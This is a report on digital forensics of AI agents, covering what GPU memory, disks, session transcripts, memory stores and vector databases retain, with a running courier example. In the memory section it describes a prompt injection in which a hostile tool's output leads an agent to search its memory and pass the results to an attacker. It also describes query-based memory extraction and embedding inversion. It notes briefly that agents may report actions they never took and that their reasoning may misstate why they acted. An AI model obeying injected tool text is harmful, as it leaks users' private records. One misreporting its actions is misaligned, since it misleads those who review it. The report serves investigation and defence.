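What remains in GPU memory after the server program ends depends on the make of GPU. *GPUBreach* (2026) observed that NVIDIA's software filled freed memory with zeros on the workstation GPU it tested. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which protects data from the owner of the machine, also erases sensitive data before the GPU can be reused, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). An examiner who arrives after the process has stopped will probably find no KV cache on such hardware.

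AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, first published in February 2025, reports that the company's Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear global memory, the large main memory of a GPU, so another program on the same GPU could read what remained. A KV cache normally sits in global memory, so a stopped model could in principle have left part of one behind. AMD lists the flaw as fixed from version 6.10 of the Linux kernel and in its own Linux drivers from May 2025. It believes that products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing, were not affected. The bulletin doesn't describe anyone recovering a conversation this way.

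Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, recovered a language model's answer from a GPU's local memory, small areas of typically 16 to 64 kilobytes that GPU programs use as scratch space. On many chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, one program could read what another had left there. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on an AMD card with about 5 megabytes of local memory in total, while a second program repeatedly copied the leftover data, collecting 181 megabytes during a single query. The input to the model's last layer was small enough to fit in local memory, and the model's weights were public, so they could repeat the last step of the computation and read the answer with few errors.

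That result comes from a running machine. The second program had to copy data while the model was writing, because the model continually overwrote its own scratch space. An examiner who arrived after the agent had stopped would find at most the last few megabytes, from the end of the last answer.

The fixes vary by vendor and device. In early 2024, Apple said that its A17 and M3 chips were protected, but Sorensen and Khlaaf still found the leak on a MacBook Air with an M2. Qualcomm had a patch for some devices. Google had confirmed the problem on some GPUs from Imagination, which released a fix in December 2023. NVIDIA and Arm reported that their current devices were not affected. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes a mode that clears leftover data between programs, which AMD expects to reduce speed somewhat. The mode is off until an administrator switches it on,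 so an AMD machine with an updated driver may still leak.

### A host without power

Without power, the contents of main memory and graphics memory fade within seconds or minutes. After that, an examiner depends on any copies of memory that the operating system or the operator wrote to disk.

Memory contents most commonly reach the disk through swap files. When main memory runs short, the operating system moves pages that programs haven't used recently to a swap file, which Windows calls the pagefile. Murtuza names these files as a possible source of llama.cpp prompts but gives no recovery rate for them. A page is usually 4 kilobytes, which is enough for the courier's whole message and some of the conversation around it. A 400-kilobyte transcript would fill about a hundred pages, and the system moves pages regardless of their contents, so an examiner would be more likely to find parts of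 a session than all of it. A KV cache in a separate GPU's memory wouldn't normally be in a swap file. If the model ran on the CPU, the cache was in main memory, and parts of it could have gone to disk too.

A hibernation file can be far more complete. When a computer hibernates, it saves to disk the contents of main memory that every program needs to resume where it stopped. If the agent was running, its current prompt should be in the file. An ordinary Windows shutdown may also write a hibernation file, but only after closing the user's programs, so an agent that ran as one of them would mostly be absent.

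Many agents run in virtual machines, whose memory can also be saved to disk. Walker and colleagues' snapshots were files on the host's disk, each with a full copy of the virtual machine's memory at one moment. An operator who takes this kind of snapshot as a backup creates the same record, and it survives a loss of power. If the disk is encrypted, the examiner needs the key to read a snapshot, a swap file or a hibernation file.

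## Disk examinations: what an installed agent leaves on a machine

Swap and hibernation files hold an agent's text by accident, but most of the evidence on an agent's disk is in files that the scaffold saves so it can resume a conversation after a restart. To use these saved files, an examiner has to know where they are and what each one leaves out.

### Comparing a disk before and after

To learn where a program keeps its data, examiners run a differential examination. They make an image of a clean machine's disk, perform one action, such as sending the agent a message, and make a second image. The differences between the two images are candidate traces of that action. The examiners then perform the next action and compare a new image with the previous one.

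The comparison includes many changes unrelated to the action, because an operating system writes to its disk constantly. Examiners filter these out, open the remaining files and check the contents against what they typed. Once they know which file holds what, they can look in the same place on a seized machine if it runs a similar version of the program.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) applied this method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's machine and takes instructions through messaging services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. OpenClaw can run commands, control a web browser, send email, schedule tasks for itself and start temporary subagents to handle parts of a job.

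The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. Then they installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian 13 Linux. They set the agent up, sent it text and voice messages, added calendar events and started subagents. After each action, they compared disk images to find files that had appeared, disappeared, or changed name, contents or date. Almost everything specific to the agent was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory.

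### What OpenClaw saves

The session transcript was the most useful record. In the version Gruber and Hilgert tested, it was a text file with one event per line. When the model requests a tool, OpenClaw writes a line with the tool's name, its arguments and a call identifier. When the tool finishes, OpenClaw writes another line with the same identifier, the output, the time and an error flag. An examiner could use the identifier to match the request to pay Marta Lind 120 euros with the receipt, even if the agent did other things in between.

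Each message from Telegram begins with a header that gives the sender's display name, handle and account number, and the date and time. The account number is the best of these for tracing a person, since Telegram users can change their display names and handles. It serves the same purpose as the registration number in the HV A's indexes, because it would still connect the courier's messages if the courier stopped using the name kestrel_88. OpenClaw also saves photos and voice notes that people send it, and the transcript gives the path to each file.

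In the transcript, the label "user" marks both incoming messages and the main agent's instructions to a subagent, so a line with that label may not have come from the owner, or from any person.

The agent's memory consists mainly of plain text files. The agent keeps one for each day and adds to it when someone tells it to remember something. Its standing instructions are to read the two most recent daily files at the start of a session. Another file holds selected long-term notes, which OpenClaw inserts into the prompt, and another holds details about the user, such as time zone and current projects. An examiner can often recover older versions of these files from the transcript, which includes the text whenever the agent reads or edits a file. The transcript will not show changes the owner makes to a memory file in an ordinary text editor.

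OpenClaw keeps one file that defines its scheduled jobs, with the time and instruction for each, and a separate history of when each job ran and how it ended. The history helps an examiner identify actions that were scheduled rather than requested just beforehand. OpenClaw also keeps earlier copies of its settings, which show roughly which model and permissions the agent had on a given date.

Deleting a session in OpenClaw removed it from the index and added "deleted" and the time to the transcript's file name, but left the transcript's contents unchanged. A subagent's transcript also often stayed on the disk after OpenClaw had removed its index entry.

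The runtime logs were much shorter-lived. OpenClaw wrote them to a temporary folder, usually one file a day, and deleted files older than 24 hours. It deleted them only when the logging component started or its settings changed. If the agent crashed and nobody restarted it, older logs could therefore remain unless the operating system cleared the folder. Investigators can check the transcript against the logs because the logs record the start and end of each tool call separately. If a call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, someone may have altered the transcript.

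OpenClaw has changed since the study and now keeps each agent's sessions and transcripts in a single SQLite database, according to its *Session state on disk*. Nous Research's *Session Storage* describes the same change in another assistant, Hermes Agent. An examiner who searched a current installation only for the file names in the study would probably miss the most recent conversations.

When a user deletes a session in OpenClaw, the program saves a compressed archive of the transcript in the database and normally another in a file, according to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*. By default, neither archive has an age limit. When an older installation moves its data into the database, OpenClaw also keeps the original text files in an archive folder with no expiry date.

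### Five classes of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's traces into five classes, each of which answers a different question about the agent.

| Class | Question | Main records in OpenClaw | In the courier's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the agent reach a decision? | Reasoning text in the transcript | Why it chose kestrel_88 |
| Identity and configuration | What was the agent, and what could it do? | Settings, persona files, credentials | Whether it could make payments |
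| Knowledge and recall | What did it know? | Daily memory files, user profile, search index | A note that kestrel_88 is reliable |
| Communication | Who dealt with it, and through which channel? | Messages, sender headers, attachments | The courier's Wednesday message |
| Actions and effects | What did it do? | Tool calls and results, history of scheduled jobs | The transfer and the receipt |

A single transcript can supply evidence in all five classes. Gruber and Hilgert tested whether the scheme fits other software by applying it to published findings on AutoGen and ChatGPT's mobile app. Every AI-specific trace fit into one of the classes, but neither program had left anything substantial under reasoning or actions. They call this check preliminary because they relied on other people's inventories and did not examine either program themselves.

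The scheme is organised around the agent and has no class for people, so an examiner who wants everything about Marta Lind has to collect it from the messages, memory files and tool calls. An intelligence service's file, by contrast, is organised around the source.

The records also differ in how much they prove. AgentDFIR, an open-source tool for collecting agents' records, grades each action by the evidence for it. The courier's payment is "requested" if the owner told the agent to make it, and "reported" if the agent wrote that it had paid, which is weak evidence because a model can describe things that never happened. The payment is "observed" if there is a record of the tool call, "corroborated" if the payment company's records agree, and "contradicted" if those records show no transfer.

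### What the disk does not show

OpenClaw builds each prompt from persona files, memory files, tool descriptions and the conversation. The version in the study did not save the finished prompt. It sometimes kept a list of the files it had inserted and their lengths, but the list could be missing or cover only the latest state. An examiner would therefore have only the material that went into the prompt, which may have changed since.

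Suppose that on Wednesday a memory file included an instruction to pay couriers only after delivery, and that the owner deleted this line by hand on Friday. A disk image made on Saturday would show the payment to Marta Lind, but no sign that the agent had ignored an instruction.

Newer versions have reduced this problem. OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles* describes a recorder, on by default, that saves the compiled context, the submitted prompt and the tools available to the model. It keeps up to 10 mebibytes for each session, enough for at most 26 full copies of a 100,000-token conversation. It discards the oldest events first and removes complete runs after 14 days. It also cuts very long strings, and a crash can lose events it hasn't yet written. An examiner who images the machine within two weeks may find something close to the real prompts, but after two months the gap is much as Gruber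 and Hilgert describe.

The scaffold can save only the reasoning that the provider returns. Gruber and Hilgert found that some models return their full reasoning as text, while the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return a summary and an encrypted version. They considered the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful. But the provider still chooses what a summary includes, and examiners have no established way to read the encrypted version.

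Even the full text of an agent's reasoning would not establish why it did something. Gruber and Hilgert cite evaluations by providers and independent researchers in which reasoning models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. For example, an agent may write that it chose kestrel_88 for good reviews when it picked the first name in the search results. The tool calls are better evidence of what the agent searched for, what it found and whom it contacted, but they don't show why it did these things.

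Identical requests can also leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a checklist that the agent reviews periodically. They give three reasons for such variation:

- the model chooses its output partly at random
- the prompt differs slightly from run to run as memory and other files change
- outside services return different responses at different times

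Settings, credentials and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, while reasoning text, the choice of tools and the agent's memory entries varied. It is therefore risky to infer much from a missing record. If there is no scheduled job for Thursday at six, the agent may have put the appointment in the checklist instead. The variation also limits what an examiner can learn by repeating a request in the laboratory, since a different result doesn't show that the first record is false.

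The study covered one operating system and a limited set of actions. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine working memory or network traffic, and they did not measure how long the traces last in normal use.

### Programs that run models locally

If an agent's model runs on the same machine, the program that runs the model may leave a second set of records. Besides capturing memory, Murtuza tested what Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp leave on the disk. For each program, on both Windows and Linux, Murtuza entered ten prompts, shut the machine down normally and searched the disk image.

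LM Studio left the most complete record. Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and all ten answers on both systems, with times, model names and settings. Murtuza also recovered all ten prompts from Ollama, but its history file contains no answers. llama.cpp has no conversation history of its own, so recovery depended on the command shell, the program in which a user types commands. The shell's history preserved prompts that were part of the command that started llama.cpp, but none from interactive mode.

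Each test used only ten prompts, but the results follow from how each program works, so they would probably hold for more prompts. The versions tested date from August 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

The test used prompts that a person typed, but an agent's scaffold sends its prompts through a programming interface, and Ollama's history file does not include those. Ollama's server log records the requests and may include their full text if detailed logging is on. LM Studio has a separate store that, according to Murtuza, captures every request, including those from other programs, but the recovery test didn't cover it. For an agent that used Ollama with its default settings, the scaffold's own transcript would be the main record of the courier, and Ollama's files would mostly show which model was running and when.

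### Coding agents

Coding agents usually keep fuller records. The French security company Intrinsec has published guides to three of them. Its *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 03* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code keeps the user's prompts in one file and stores separate transcripts for each project, which also include the agent's answers and tool calls. An examiner who opened only the prompt file would not see what the agent did.

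Transcripts can vary greatly in size. In *Lab Notes*, a security researcher reports that a simple request to Claude Code led to 97 commands, all recorded in the transcript with their complete output. Willison (2025), a software developer, had 379 megabytes of these transcripts on one machine. *Lab Notes* also points out that nothing in the files protects them against alteration, so an examiner needs other evidence, such as the operating system's logs, to confirm that a transcript hasn't been changed.

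Anthropic states that Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Conversations that the user started or last continued in the company's desktop app or in Cowork, its product for office tasks, have no age limit. Claude Code does the deleting itself, so transcripts should remain past 30 days on a machine that nobody uses. The cleanup does not delete the agent's memory files, so two months after the delivery, an examiner might find a note that kestrel_88 is reliable but nothing about the locker, the envelope or the payment.

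Codex leaves similar files. Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 02* describes full session files, stored in folders by date, and a history file that contains only the user's prompts. Kramer's *Blacklight* (2026) also lists a session index and a folder of archived sessions. After each response, Codex records how many tokens the model used, with a separate count for reasoning. Examiners can use that separate count to see when the model did a lot of reasoning, even though they can't read the reasoning itself.

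OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, stores its sessions and messages in one SQLite database. Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 01* describes a table of sessions, with their titles, times and models, and a table of messages. Databases like this can contain more than the program displays. Murtuza notes that deleted records may remain in a SQLite database's unused space, and that recent changes may be in a separate file where SQLite writes them first.

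### The ChatGPT Windows application

In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025), Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues simulated three crimes on a Windows 11 computer: writing a phishing email, changing the name on an image of a credit card and altering an employee's record. They made disk images, captured working memory before and after they removed the application, and exported the account's data.

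After Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues removed ChatGPT and switched the computer off, entries in the Windows registry, the system's database of settings, still showed that it had been installed. The disk images also gave them file locations and a timeline. They state that they recovered the prompt history from the disk images as well, but the conversation text they show comes from working memory and the account export. The study is therefore good evidence that a disk can show that the application was installed and used, but weak evidence that it holds the conversations.

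The account export contained the conversations and information about the user, so the account is a better source than the disk. The application in this study was a chat program that did not use tools on the computer, so the results can't show what tool records a later version might leave.

### How long the records last

The table gives the default settings. For the three programs that Murtuza tested, these are the settings of August 2025.

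| Program | Main record on the disk | How long it lasts by default | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Database of transcripts | Ordinary conversations have no fixed age limit; scheduled runs with their own session last 24 hours | Prompts as the model received them, after 14 days |
| Claude Code | Project transcripts | 30 days; no age limit for desktop app and Cowork sessions | Full reasoning |
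| Codex | Session files by date | Intrinsec reports no age limit | Readable full reasoning |
| OpenCode | Database of messages | Intrinsec reports no age limit | Depends on the model |
| LM Studio | Conversation files | Until the user deletes them | Requests from other programs, unless the separate store has them |
| Ollama | Prompt history | Until the user deletes it | Answers, and requests from other programs |
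| llama.cpp | Shell history | Depends on the shell | Anything typed in interactive mode |
| ChatGPT for Windows | Registry entries and application files | Registry entries outlasted removal of the application | Conversation text |

After 30 days, OpenClaw moves ordinary conversations out of the active list but keeps their text in the database. It removes old material when an agent's records exceed 10 gigabytes, beginning with the archives of deleted and reset sessions.

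### When the model or the agent runs elsewhere

*FALC* (2026), a proposed framework for examining AI systems, notes that traces of use may be on the user's device, a server or both. If only the model is remote, the disk of the machine running the agent still holds the conversation, because the scaffold assembles every prompt there. That disk does not hold the model's weights, the provider's records or, in many cases, the model's full reasoning.

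With a local model, the examiner also has the weights. According to Murtuza, the header of a model file in the common GGUF format lists the model's design, numerical precision and context length, and Ollama keeps checksums for every part of a model. An examiner can use these to identify the exact model and rerun it on the recorded prompts, though its answers may differ.

If the whole agent runs elsewhere, the user's computer may hold almost no record of it. Claude Code's web sessions run on virtual machines that Anthropic manages, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. OpenClaw's owner can also run its central program on another machine and control it from a laptop. The database is then on the remote machine, so the laptop's files do not reflect what the agent is using, according to OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*. An examiner who seized only the laptop might wrongly conclude that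 the agent had hardly done anything.

A transcript that has disappeared from a user's computer could still be available from Anthropic. The company keeps Claude Code data for its usual 30 days, or for five years if a consumer lets it train on the data.

A remote transcript can also preserve messages that someone deletes from the chat. Anthropic explains that deleting or editing a Slack message does not remove it from a Claude Tag transcript that already includes it. If the courier had used Slack and later deleted the message naming Marta Lind, the name would still be in Anthropic's copy.

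### Encrypted disks

The recovery results above do not apply to an encrypted disk that the examiner cannot unlock. Murtuza assumed that the suspect had not used full-disk encryption, and Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues left it out of their tests. Gruber and Hilgert worked on their own virtual machine, so they did not have to get past encryption. Without the key, the examiner sees only random-looking data and cannot read any transcripts, memory files or shell history.

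How easily an examiner can read an agent's files therefore depends on the state of the machine when it is seized. Claude Code's transcripts are plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions, so an examiner could copy them from a running, unlocked machine in minutes. If the machine is off, the examiner needs the password or a recovery key to decrypt the disk. An agent that works around the clock helps investigators because its machine is normally on.

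Encryption on a provider's servers is less of an obstacle. Anthropic encrypts its disks, but its own systems have to read the data, so the company can normally retrieve what it still holds. Amazon and Google let customers manage their own encryption keys. If a customer does, investigators may also need that customer's cooperation.

### The courier's traces on an OpenClaw machine

If the courier's agent was a current version of OpenClaw that used Telegram, examiners with an unlocked copy of the disk should be able to find all six facts, although some are in more fragile records than others.

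| Fact | Best record on the disk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account handle | The header of each message, with the account number | Other messaging services may provide less detail |
| Real name | The text of the Wednesday message; the payment request | It is only the name the courier gave |
| How the agent found the courier | The result of a web search in an earlier session | Nothing in the Wednesday session points to it |
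| Task | The agent's outgoing message | The message may refer to instructions sent earlier |
| Payment | The tool call and its receipt | The receipt does not show who controls the receiving account |
| Next contact | The Wednesday messages; a scheduled job, the checklist or a memory file | The agent may have used any of the three for its reminder |

The handle may also appear outside the conversation. OpenClaw lets its owner restrict who can message the agent, and for Telegram it keeps the list of permitted senders in a separate file. If the owner used this list, the courier's account would have to be on it.

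The record of the search is the one examiners are most likely to lose. If the owner asked for a courier in an ordinary conversation, the search results should still be in the database months later. But if the agent searched during a scheduled run with its own session, OpenClaw removes that session from the session store after 24 hours. An archived copy of the transcript may survive, but in a different place from the courier's messages. If a subagent did the search, the results would be in the subagent's transcript, and the main session might have only a short summary such as "found a courier with good reviews".

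The date of the image affects the other records too. In an image taken on Friday, the day after the appointment, examiners could expect to find the conversation, the compiled prompts and the history of Thursday's scheduled job. Three weeks later, the prompts would be past their 14-day limit and the job history past its seven-day limit. The conversation would remain, with the handle, the name, the task, the payment and the agreed time, but there might be no record that the agent made contact on Thursday unless the courier replied.

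A Claude Code installation would have most of the same information in its project transcripts, but by default it keeps them for only 30 days. The courier's handle would be less certain to appear there, because that would depend on whether the messaging tool included it in its output.

Investigators also can't confirm from the disk that Marta Lind is the courier's real name. She might be a friend who lent her account, or the courier might have made the name up. The payment company may have checked the account holder's identity, and the messaging service may have a telephone number for kestrel_88. If both lead to the same person, investigators have much better evidence of who the courier is than anything on the agent's machine.

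## Memory stores and retrieval databases: tests of recovery and accuracy

After the transcripts expire, an agent's memory store may be the only record on the machine that still mentions the courier. The store is usually easy to read, but a model chose and worded most of its contents, so it can contain errors that a transcript normally wouldn't.

### How a conversation becomes a stored memory

Suppose the courier's Wednesday message reads: "Envelope in hand. Please send the transfer to Marta Lind. Thursday at six works." An agent with a typical memory system would process it in six steps.

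1. Select: the software gives a model the latest messages and asks which facts are worth keeping. The model might choose the payee and the appointment and skip the envelope.
2. Summarise: the model rewrites those facts as short statements, such as "kestrel_88 wants payment sent to Marta Lind".
3. Write: the scaffold saves each statement with an identifier, the time and usually the user or session it came from.
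4. Index: an embedding model turns the statement into a list of numbers, which the database adds to its search index.
5. Retrieve: when the agent prepares Thursday's message, the software embeds the new request, finds the entries with the closest embeddings and copies their text into the prompt.
6. Update: when a later conversation produces a related fact, the model compares it with the existing entries and adds, rewrites, merges or deletes.

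Not every agent does all of this. OpenClaw's memory files, for example, are plain text that the agent edits directly. Han and colleagues list versioning as an optional part of the last step. A store that keeps versions would still hold a statement after the agent had replaced it.

The first two steps and the last send conversation text to a model, often many times. Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, measured these calls for several memory systems. For every 100,000 tokens of conversation, Mem0 made about 48 calls to a model and sent it 231,000 tokens, while A-Mem made about 1,400 calls and sent 2.1 million. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the courier's original words may therefore stay in the provider's request logs for as long as it keeps those logs, even if the agent's own store never held them.

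### Stores that keep the dialogue and stores that keep facts

As Du describes it, MemGPT, a design from 2023, treated the context window as a small main memory and added two larger stores, a searchable database of past messages and an archive indexed by embeddings. The model moved text between them by calling tools, one to add a note to main memory and another to search the archive. The contents of the notes depended on how well the model followed its instructions, but the message database didn't depend on the model's judgement.

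Newer systems tend to store either a rewritten version of the dialogue or the dialogue itself. Mem0, from 2025, rewrites dialogue into compact statements and searches those. Threader, which Cai and colleagues built, keeps the original dialogue. A small classifier labels each new turn as continuing the current topic or starting a new one, and the system stores each run of turns on one topic as a segment. It then makes separate embeddings for the user's side, the assistant's side and the whole segment, because a long answer can otherwise outweigh a short fact from the user. Threader doesn't use a language model to rewrite anything, and it indexes 100,000 tokens in about 18 seconds.

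Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *MemSifter*, also keep the raw sessions. They train a small model to read the history when a task arrives and rank the ten most relevant sessions, which go to the main model. They argue that summarising and fact extraction discard details that may matter later, and that most of this work is wasted because agents never reuse most stored memories.

An examiner with Threader's store could read the Wednesday message as the courier wrote it, next to whatever the agent had asked. In Mem0's store, the examiner might find only the payee and the appointment. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction between raw storage, where each entry corresponds to one stretch of recorded activity, and refined entries, which become independent of that activity. If a refined entry has no session identifier, the examiner may be unable to tell which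 conversation or conversations it came from.

### One entry in a vector database

An entry in a vector database, which is a database that searches by embedding, usually has three parts. The courier's message might look like this:

- the passage: the 80 characters of the message, or a statement drawn from it
- the embedding: 1,536 numbers, if the operator uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small
- metadata: an identifier, the time, the session, the sender and perhaps a score for importance

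At four bytes per number, the embedding takes 6,144 bytes, about 77 times as much as the message, but it can't replace the text. The agent's model reads tokens, so once the search finds the closest embedding, the software has to put the matching passage into the prompt. Most systems therefore store the passage next to the embedding, and anyone who can open the database can read it without any special technique.

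The metadata deserves as much attention as the passage. A time in an entry may be when the event happened, when the agent wrote the entry or when the agent last changed it. In Du's example from a simulated town of AI characters, an entry describes Isabella seeing Klaus painting in the park at 3pm, and it is stored with a timestamp, an importance score and an embedding. The text of that entry includes the time of the event. "Thursday at six" doesn't include a date, so an examiner would need the metadata to work out which Thursday.

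Some entries contain an embedding but no passage. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted databases to which the owner sends only embeddings. The service returns the number of the matching document, and the owner's computer looks up the text. Investigators who seized only the hosted database would have the embeddings but not the text.

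### When only the embeddings survive

Recovering text from an embedding is called inversion. If $e$ is the stored embedding and $\phi$ the embedding model, the task is to find the text whose embedding is most similar to $e$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Trying every text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{144}$ passages of 32 tokens. Morris and colleagues instead trained two models for a method called Vec2Text. The first model guesses a passage from the target embedding. The software then embeds the guess, and the second model uses the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings to produce a better guess. This second step repeats up to 50 times. The strongest setting also uses beam search, which keeps several of the best candidates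 at each round.

"Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text" describes a method for reconstructing passages from their embeddings. With GTR-base, an openly available embedding model, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, although its first guess was never exactly right. With OpenAI's embedding model of the time, it exactly recovered 60.9% of passages about 32 tokens long, but only 8% of those about 81 tokens long.

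| Source | Embedding model | Passages | Best result | What the method needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92% exact | Millions of training passages and repeated use of the embedding model |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI, 2022 model | About 81 tokens | 8% exact | The same |
| Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | 24.5% exact on general instructions, 14.4% on Wikipedia | The same, but with at most five rounds of correction |
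| Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Three open models | 32 tokens | 13.1% exact | Two million training passages, then only the embedding |
| Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text* | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Web passages | ROUGE-L of about 26 out of 100 | No training, but repeated use of the embedding model |

The newer exact-match rates are lower than the best one from 2023, but this doesn't show that newer embeddings are safer. Elaasar and Lopes didn't use beam search, which in the 2023 experiments had raised the rate for OpenAI's model from 14.8% to 60.9%. They also tested 800 texts in each category, none from the collection they trained the inversion models on. An examiner with more resources could probably exceed 24.5%, though by how much is unclear.

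Kim and colleagues studied a different case, in which the examiner has no text-and-embedding pairs to train on. A language model proposes the next word, and the software sends the most promising candidates to the target's embedding model and uses the returned embeddings to guide the choice of the following word. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, with 100 for identical texts. At a score of 26, the subject may be recognisable, but most of the wording is wrong. They report a score 1.8 times as high as the best rival method's, but they allowed the rivals only 1,000 training texts, and Vec2Text normally uses millions.

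Xiao's method fills in all the words of a passage together and doesn't need the embedding model after training. It got 81.3% of tokens right for one embedding model, but this was measured on the training data, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on unseen text.

#### Where inversion fails

Length is the clearest limit on recovering text from an embedding. Morris and colleagues recovered many individual words from news articles cut to 128 tokens, but the reconstructed sentences bore little resemblance to the originals. Agents often index much longer passages. A session in LongMemEval, a common memory test, averages about 2,100 tokens, and none of these experiments suggests that a session that long could be recovered from one embedding.

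The examiner also needs to know which model produced the embeddings. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every reconstruction method it reviewed required either access to that model or some leaked pairs of text and embedding. Anyone can use the commercial models for a fee until the provider withdraws them. When the model is unknown, a method described in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) may help. It learns to translate embeddings from one model's space into another's without matching pairs. In two of the paper's tests, the translated embedding was closest to the correct counterpart 95% and 99% of the time. The examiner would still have to reconstruct the text from the translated embedding, which adds a second source of error.

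Predictable text is easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of health questions exactly, and they suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of..." may have helped. Investigators mostly want names, handles and amounts, which are hard to predict and so probably harder to recover. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how many names or numbers they recovered.

Morris and colleagues tested name recovery on hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted invented names. They cut each note to 32 tokens and recovered 89% of full names, but got only 26% of the notes exactly right. The errors can look convincing, as when "Rhona Arntson" came back as "Rhona Arpson" in one note. Marta Lind could come back as Marta Lund, and an examiner could not tell from the text that a letter was wrong. The examiner could tell from a cosine below 1 that something in the passage was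 wrong, but not which word.

Embeddings are also good for checking a text that someone already has, because two different texts almost never have the same embedding. Morris and colleagues therefore treat a cosine of exactly 1 as proof that the guess is the original. If the messaging service supplied the courier's Wednesday message, an examiner could embed it and look for a match in the agent's database. A match would show that the agent had indexed those words. Without a match, the agent might still have stored the message with a header, as part of a longer passage or in summary.

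### Deleted entries in vector indexes

Many vector databases search with an HNSW index, a network in which each embedding is linked to its nearest neighbours. To answer a query, the software starts at one embedding and follows links towards closer ones. Removing an embedding would break the paths that run through it, so databases commonly mark it as deleted and skip it in the results.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested what remains on disk after deletion. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each of three systems and deleted 500. In ChromaDB, ordinary queries for the deleted entries returned nothing, but the researchers opened the index file directly and recovered all 500 embeddings, practically unchanged. The type of index they tested in FAISS, a search library from Meta, has no delete function, so every embedding stayed. They could not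 read Weaviate's files in the same way. Its storage grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings were still there but doesn't prove it.

An embedding on disk is useful only to the extent that someone can reconstruct its text. Chakraborttii and colleagues ran Vec2Text on the deleted entries without training it further. They recovered 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of places and 6.2% of organisations from 98 biographies of living people. Some of that could have come from similar entries that were still live, so they also examined the 50 deleted records with the most distinctive contents, and recovered a name or other identifying detail from 9 of them. They recovered about half of the surnames from synthetic medical records, but almost nothing from 100 real intensive-care notes, which were full of doctors' shorthand. Morris and colleagues had done far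 better with notes from the same hospital collection, but they had cut each note to 32 tokens.

An examiner should look for the text of a deleted passage before trying to invert its embedding. ChromaDB records deletions in an SQLite database, so if that database held the passage, its text may still be in the file's unused space. A backup from before the deletion is even better because it may contain the complete entry.

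### Getting records out by questioning the agent

Investigators who can talk to a running agent but can't open its database might ask it what it remembers. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this approach as an attack on agents that store past users' instructions along with the agent's solutions, and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. The experimenters could only send questions, which they had to word so that the agent retrieved old records and returned them through its normal output. For some agents, that output is an action such as running code rather than a written answer. The experimenters succeeded in extracting private records from the agents' memory.

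Those agents kept all users' records together. Many commercial products now give each user a separate memory, so a question from one account can't retrieve another's entries. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes a way around this. The attacker controls one of the agent's tools, and the text it returns prompts the agent to search its own memory and pass the results to another tool the attacker controls. The effect can continue while the user keeps chatting in the same session. The earlier studies generally assumed that an attacker could ask unlimited questions, which rate limits or monitoring might prevent.

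Questioning the agent has drawbacks as a way to collect evidence. Each search returns only the few entries closest to the question, so someone who doesn't already know about the courier may never ask a question that retrieves the relevant entry. Questioning also can't reach deleted entries, because the agent's search skips them. The conversation may also change the store. If an investigator asks whether Marta Lind worked for the agent, the memory system may save a new entry connecting the two, and a later examiner could mistake it for an old one. Copying the database before questioning the agent avoids that problem.

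The model also writes the answer, and it can leave out or invent details. Tests of ordinary memory systems give some idea of how often this happens even when nobody is trying to trick the agent.

### How accurate the stores are

LongMemEval has 500 questions about long conversation histories between a user and an assistant. A memory system processes the history, and a model then answers using whatever the system retrieves. Cai and colleagues tested eight systems with the same answering model, GPT-5-mini, and had another model grade the answers. The table shows the percentage correct for three of the systems.

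| What the question is about | Mem0 | EverMemOS | Threader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the user said | 81.4 | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| Something the assistant said | 42.9 | 80.4 | 98.2 |
| A preference of the user's | 26.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Facts from several sessions | 44.4 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| A fact that later changed | 71.8 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| When things happened | 61.7 | 82.0 | 91.0 |
| All questions | 57.2 | 84.8 | 90.6 |

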